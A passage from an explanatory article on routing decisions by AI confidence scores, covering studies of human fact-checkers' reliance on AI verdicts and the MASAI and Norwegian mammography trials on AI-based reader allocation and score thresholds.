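| The direction of the bias | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong information | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The model's confidence was highest when it had no information about the answer, and low when its predictions were almost perfect. Sending the low-confidence dice to an expert worked no better than sending dice chosen at random. Reporting the confidence with more or fewer decimals would not have helped here.

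Lail argues that a model can be uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because people disagree about the answer, and that expert labels help only with lack of knowledge. In a test on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, Lail ranked the pairs by an estimate of how much of the model's uncertainty came from lack of knowledge. For the same number of expert labels, this removed 83% more error than ranking by overall uncertainty, but it did no better than the much simpler rule of sending experts the pairs with the fewest labels so far.

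Routing may also get harder as the number of possible answers grows. Methods that use a confidence threshold to guarantee a certain level of agreement with people assume that higher confidence means a lower risk of disagreement. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports simulations in which this relationship weakened as the number of candidate answers rose. The paper proposes narrowing the candidates to a short list first, then letting the AI choose only when it is confident enough. If each stage is allowed to fail up to 5% of the time, the guaranteed agreement is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The DeepMind sentences had only two possible verdicts, so they were an easy case in this respect.

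### What the raters saw

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters from the same pool into ten groups of about 72, with first-wave participants spread evenly across them. Each group received the 611 sentences with confidence of 0.75 or lower. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences that the routing rule would send to people.

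One group had no help. Six groups saw displays that differed in whether they included the AI's evidence and reasoning, its judgments, and its confidence. An eighth group saw only the search results, and a ninth saw the search results with quotations the AI had selected as evidence. The tenth saw a "debate" between two complete outputs, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

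When raters saw the AI's confidence, it appeared as a word with a rounded percentage, such as "low (65%)". The researchers told raters they could read the percentage as the chance that the AI's verdict was correct.

The table compares three of the groups. The figure of 45% follows from the others in its row.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
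|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(One caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but 67.3% appears repeatedly in its appendix and fits the other two columns.)

Search results with evidence were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. The result is fairly weak statistically, because the researchers compared nine displays with the baseline and the improvement would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

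Raters who saw the AI's judgments with its confidence over-relied on the AI. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, as did raters who saw judgments with evidence and reasoning. Judgments alone had no significant effect, so the confidence score may seem to be the cause.

The detailed results don't really support that. In the statistical model, the effect of judgments with confidence on these sentences was −0.356, close to the −0.343 for at least one display that counted as harmless. Where raters also saw evidence and reasoning, the harm was slightly smaller with the confidence score (−0.64) than without it (−0.77). A verdict with a confidence score misled people compared with no help, but it is unclear whether the score made the verdict more misleading.

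The study also can't show whether a coarse score is better than a fine one. Every display that showed confidence gave both the word and the number, such as "low" and "65%", so no group saw only one of them. For the 280 sentences, the number could only be between 50% and 62%, so the word must have been "low" every time, because even 65% counts as "low".

The routing rule had already used most of the information in the score. If the scores were spread evenly over those 12 points, replacing them all with their average would add only $0.12^2/12 = 0.0012$ to a Brier score of about 0.24, an increase of 0.5%. Even a rater who made perfect use of the exact scores could hardly have benefited from them. Raters needed to know that the AI was less reliable than they were on these sentences. When an unaided rater and the AI disagreed, the rater was right about 58% of the time.

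### Evidence instead of a confidence number

Raters can use a confidence score to decide how much weight to give the AI's verdict. A quotation from a website lets them judge the evidence for themselves, so it can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In a direct comparison, raters who saw search results and evidence were significantly more accurate than those who saw judgments and confidence.

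In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and, as evidence, two source documents that opened with a click. People had five minutes per claim to accept the verdict or ask for more research. They reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the AI's certainty in 31%.

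Certainty affected participants' decisions, as they accepted 62.6% of verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of the others. This didn't help them, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that right and wrong verdicts were equally likely to have high certainty. Yet participants accepted 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The certainty can't explain that difference, so it was probably due mostly to the evidence. But every participant could open the documents, so there is no comparison group without evidence.

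The percentages in that experiment were also hard to interpret. For example, the AI judged a claim about windmills to be false "with 31% certainty". If 31% were the probability that the claim was false, "true" would have been the better verdict. The number came from a different measure of uncertainty, but raters could not have known this from the screen.

Evidence helps only if people look at it. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to outside sources between 10% and 28% of the time. In their own study, the documents were on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants who also had a written explanation from the AI opened fewer documents.

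Offering people the AI's answers is riskier. Xu and colleagues took the questions where an AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The researchers call this over-reliance, although people did no worse on the AI's mistakes than without help. Most of the gain came from people adopting the AI's correct answers, which adds little to what the AI can do alone.

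### When raters get better

Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence to see what evidence could add to routing, so they reopened the evidence condition to everyone who had taken part before. These raters were right on the 280 sentences 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority. The combined system reached 91.3% with their majority verdicts, up from 89.3% in the first wave.

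Some of those two points probably came from practice. In a third wave, raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1% in the first. On the 280 doubtful sentences, unaided accuracy was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Raters had done more fact-checking by then, some of it for other teams, though the better raters may have been more likely to come back.

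Evidence no longer made a noticeable difference to these practised raters. The combined system scored 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. The fullest display, which included evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence, now reduced accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

This wave covered all 1,918 sentences, so raters saw both high and low scores, and "low" could have stood out as a warning. Combined accuracy still fell to 88.9% when confidence was shown. It fell almost as far, to 89.3%, when raters saw the same display without confidence, so most of the drop seems to have come from the AI's reasoning and judgments.

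In a separate test, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61% to 67%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still followed its mistakes.

As raters improve, it can make sense to send them more cases. With majority verdicts from unaided raters, the best cutoff in the third wave was 0.70 instead of 0.62. Keeping the old two-level flag would have lowered combined accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

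## Mammography screening sorted by a ten-level score

The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) used a rule to determine whether one radiologist or two would read each woman's mammograms. The rule covered about 53,000 women and was similar to DeepMind's routing rule, which sent 280 doubtful sentences to people.

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second catches some cancers that the first misses. Nearly all of the results are normal, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether it is safe to use an AI score to choose which mammograms get a second reader.

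Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

| Score | Radiologists | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
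| 1 to 7 | one | the score |
| 8 or 9 | one | the score and marked regions |
| 10 | two | the score and marked regions |
| 10H (the top 1%) | two | the same, with an extra flag |

The radiologists first looked at the images without the marked regions, then with them. They had instructions to recall women with the 10H flag for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but the decision was always theirs.

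### How a continuous output becomes ten levels

Transpara finds suspicious regions in the images and scores each region from 1 to 100. In a recent version, a proprietary look-up table converts the highest region score into an examination score (Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*). The examination score is continuous, so it can be 7.5 or 9.8. The ten levels divide this scale so that each holds about a tenth of screening examinations.

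A level is therefore a rank, not a probability. Screening found cancer in only 7% of the women in MASAI who scored 10. The next table covers about the first 40,000 women in the AI group, excluding 306 who had no score.

| Score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, without the flag | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
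| 10H | 490 | 136 | 278 |

Equal-sized levels make work easier to plan, but here the last level holds 208 cancers and the other nine hold 36 in total, so the scale is coarsest where most of the cancers are.

The trial's designers split score 10 at a continuous score of 9.8, which they chose from the distribution of scores among the women being screened. Radiologists saw a flag in their worklist for women above the cut, the 10H group. Flagged women were about nine times as likely to have a cancer found as other women who scored 10, although the instruction to recall them may have added a little to that difference.

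### What the trial found

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the full trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*

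| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The trial was designed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, and it did, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. It did not show that interval cancers fell. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

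Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm. In the first 80,000 women, AI-supported reading found 60 cancers that had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, compared with 38 under standard reading. Some cancers of this kind never progress. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI tested a whole workflow. The AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the score, the marked regions, the flag and the recall instruction. All the scores in the AI group were on the same scale, so we can't tell from the results whether radiologists would have done better with three levels or with two decimals.

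### What one cut separates

In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023), Koch, Larsen and colleagues ran the same version of Transpara on old mammograms with known outcomes. It gave a score of 10 to 92.7% of screen-detected cancers, 40.0% of interval cancers and 9.1% of negative examinations.

Koch and colleagues' sample had one cancer for about every ten healthy women, far more than in real screening. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) provides realistic cancer rates. The figures below apply Koch and colleagues' percentages to those rates for 10,000 women.

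| | Score 10 | Scores 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 55 | 4 |
| Interval cancers | 7 | 11 |
| No cancer | 905 | 9,018 |

About 6% of the women above the cut have cancer, compared with less than 0.2% of those below it. The seven interval cancers above the cut are the ones the AI might help radiologists find earlier, since the radiologists had missed them or judged them harmless. But 905 healthy women have the same score as the women with these seven cancers.

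### Moving the cut

Hovda and colleagues tested a different system, Vara, on about a million Norwegian examinations and counted the cancers in examinations that scored below each of several possible cutoffs. If no radiologist read the examinations below a cutoff, the programme would miss the screen-detected cancers among them. The last column assumes that two radiologists now read each examination and that a radiologist reads 50 an hour, the figure Lång and colleagues use.

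| Examinations below the cut | Screen-detected cancers below it (of 5,977) | Reading hours saved per extra cancer missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 970 |
| 70% | 107 | 95 |
| 80% | 200 | 44 |
| 90% | 423 | 18 |

Each row counts only the hours and cancers added since the row above. Reading the first half of the examinations takes many hours and finds very few cancers, but beyond that point, skipping examinations saves rapidly fewer hours for each cancer missed. By the same reasoning that set the bank's threshold, a programme willing to spend 30 hours of reading time to find one more cancer should stop skipping examinations at 80%.

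Leaving mammograms unread also removes a check on the AI. Of the 107 cancers below the 70% cutoff, 12 looked at least moderately suspicious to both radiologists.

Reducing the number of readings for low-scoring mammograms is much less risky if one radiologist still reads them. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 ways of dividing the work between AI and radiologists, using Transpara scores for 122,969 examinations and the radiologists' original decisions. Double reading had found 752 cancers in these examinations.

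| Rule | Readings saved | Cancers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 unread, the rest read twice | 50% | 17 |
| 1 to 7 unread, the rest read twice | 70% | 33 |
| 1 to 9 unread, 10 read twice | 90% | 99 |
| 1 to 7 read once, the rest read twice | 35% | 6 |
| 1 to 5 unread, 6 to 7.5 read once, the rest read twice | 63% | 21 |

Having one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 7 reduces the number of missed cancers from 33 to 6, but halves the saving. These radiologists had worked without AI, so the figures don't include any effect of seeing the score.

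In MASAI, moving the threshold for a second reader would have changed the workload less. If two radiologists had also read examinations scored 8 and 9, the workload reduction would have fallen from 44% to about 37%. If two had read only the flagged examinations, it would have risen to only about 47%, because one radiologist has to read every examination. The women who would then have lost their second reader had 72 of the 244 cancers found.

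Copenhagen's screening programme started single reading for examinations with scores up to 5 in November 2021 and raised the limit to 7 in May 2022 (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024, *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography*). The programme's head reports that the recall rate was 2.72% before the change and 2.29% after it (Vejborg, 2026, *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*). There was no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

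Single readers in Copenhagen found 14 cancers among 53,438 low-risk examinations. All 14 were new or had changed since the previous mammogram. The radiologists could see the earlier mammograms but the AI could not, so adding decimals to its score would not have supplied that information.

### Choosing a cut takes more detail than using it

As with the fact-checking rule, two levels are enough to apply a threshold but not to choose one. To choose one, a screening programme has to count the cancers and the readings on either side of several possible thresholds.

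A ten-level score allows nine possible cuts, which was enough for Copenhagen to move its cut from 5 to 7. Larsen and colleagues needed the continuous score for their cut at 7.5, although a cut at 7 or 8 might have worked about as well. Ten levels are too coarse for the four cuts that Hovda and colleagues tried at the top of the scale, because if the levels were equal in size, every examination above any of those cuts would score 10.

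| Examinations above the cut | Screen-detected cancers above it | Interval cancers above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 38.2% |
| 3% | 81.5% | 19.0% |
| 2% | 76.1% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 63.5% | 8.1% |

A programme might want to send the top-scoring 1% of examinations straight to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. Hovda and colleagues estimate that this would raise the share of examinations discussed only from 8.8% to 9.2%. These would include 96 interval cancers that neither radiologist had picked out, though the radiologists might not recognise them all at the meeting.

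Some cutoffs need several decimals. In a Danish simulation, *An artificial intelligence based mammography screening protocol* (2022), the AI recalled the most suspicious women without any radiologist reading their images. The researchers set the recall cutoff on a separate group of women to match the radiologists' performance, and Vejborg gives its value as 9.989. Rounding to one decimal would have made it 10.0, the top of the scale. The scale squeezes the most suspicious examinations into a very narrow range, so the extra decimals don't show that the AI estimated any woman's risk that precisely. A scale based on percentages of examinations would need fewer digits for the same cutoff.

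Choosing a cut also takes a lot of data. A clinic that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about two screen-detected cancers below Hovda and colleagues' 70% cut and four below the 80% cut. However exact the scores were, the clinic could not determine which cut was better from a year of its own results. It would have to rely on larger studies or pool its records with other clinics.

### Scores from 0 to 100

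Other products use a longer scale with a preset threshold. Lunit's Insight MMG gives scores from 0 to 100, and Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, counted 40 or more as positive. An earlier study had set that threshold to match the average radiologist's specificity. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* used the developer's recommended threshold of 10 for the same product. It also tested 10.5, to match the average reader's sensitivity, and 4.5, to match the average reader's specificity.

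A score of 30 would be positive in one study and negative in the other. A radiologist who sees "30" needs to know the local threshold, and preferably how many women with that score have cancer.

Transpara's region scores also go up to 100, but the vendor groups them into low (up to 42), intermediate (43 to 74) and elevated risk. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* tested a version in which the exact score was unavailable for low-risk regions.

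The last digit of the score probably means little for an individual woman. Alström and colleagues took five images of an artificial breast containing a lesion, without changing the machine's settings. The lesion's score ranged from 33 to 56 and averaged 42. The test used only one artificial lesion, and real examinations combine several images, but a radiologist still shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 41 and 44. Exact scores can still help a screening programme choose a cutoff, because much of this random variation averages out over thousands of women.

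### The number or the flag

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then, after a six-week gap, with it. In the second reading, the radiologists saw the AI's score, the regions it marked and its positive or negative classification.

| | Radiologists without AI | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
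| Sensitivity | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Specificity | 67% | 86% | 96% |

The radiologists moved towards the AI's balance between missed cancers and false alarms. After seeing the AI's output, they changed 168 individual readings from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Of those 168 readings, 57 were of women who had cancer. The radiologists saw the AI's score and verdict together, so either could have caused the shift.

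MASAI's radiologists were instructed to recall all women marked 10H except obvious false alarms, but they recalled 38.6% of them. They recalled about 9.5% of the other women who scored 10, and 1.2% of those who scored lower. The higher recall rates at higher scores don't show that the radiologists used the score, since images with higher scores would generally have looked more suspicious to them anyway.

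MASAI's records could help to answer the question. Women with continuous scores of 9.7 and 9.9 should have fairly similar risks, but only those at 9.9 were flagged. A sharp jump in recalls at 9.8 would indicate that the flag and its instruction changed decisions, while a gradual rise would suggest that they had little effect. Lång and colleagues' safety analysis does not report this comparison. In 2025, Hovda and colleagues still described the influence of AI scores and markings on radiologists as unclear.

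A programme can also use the score without showing it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists read examinations without seeing the AI's results. Any examination above a preset score went to the consensus meeting, even if no radiologist had selected it.

### Where a clinic would use finer scores

Staffing is the simplest case in which a clinic could use a finer score than the ten levels. If a clinic screens 40,000 women a year, each level holds about 4,000 examinations. Extending double reading to one more level takes about 80 hours of a radiologist's time. A clinic with only 40 hours available could use the continuous score to choose the more suspicious half of that level. The Danish researchers suggested adjusting their recall threshold for programmes with single readers, limited resources or non-specialist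 radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Copenhagen study confirms AI's value in breast screening*.

A fixed threshold can also select a different share of women in a new setting. About 7% of women in MASAI's safety analysis scored 10, compared with 10.6% in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study of women attending their first screening. At the clinic with 40,000 women, that difference would mean roughly 1,400 more second readings a year. The mammography machine also matters, and *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) calls setting the threshold a critical task. When Google tried its system at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, the threshold needed recalibrating because the distribution of cases had shifted (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation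 of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026).

A software update can have the same effect. Suppose the share of women scoring 10 rises overnight from 7% to 10%. A clinic that stores only the levels can see that something has changed, but it can't restore the old share. A clinic with continuous scores can find the new cutoff that selects 7% of women. It should then check that this cutoff still catches the same cancers by running the new version on old mammograms with known outcomes. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms for this purpose.

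Finer scores also help order a reading queue. In Hovda and colleagues' data, the most suspicious tenth of the examinations contained 5,546 screen-detected cancers. If radiologists read that group in order of score, they would find 68% of these cancers in the first tenth of the queue, compared with 10% in random order. A single extra level provides much of this benefit. In MASAI, the 10H flag marked 17% of the women who scored 10, and these women had 65% of the cancers found among all who scored 10. If radiologists read the whole queue, the order affects only how soon they reach each woman's images.

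Auditing the low end of the scale is harder. If nobody reads the examinations below a cut, the cancers among them are found only when symptoms appear or at a later screening. A clinic could have radiologists read a random sample, but below the 70% cut there were only 0.15 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 examinations. To find ten, radiologists would have to read about 66,500 examinations twice each, which would take roughly 2,700 hours.
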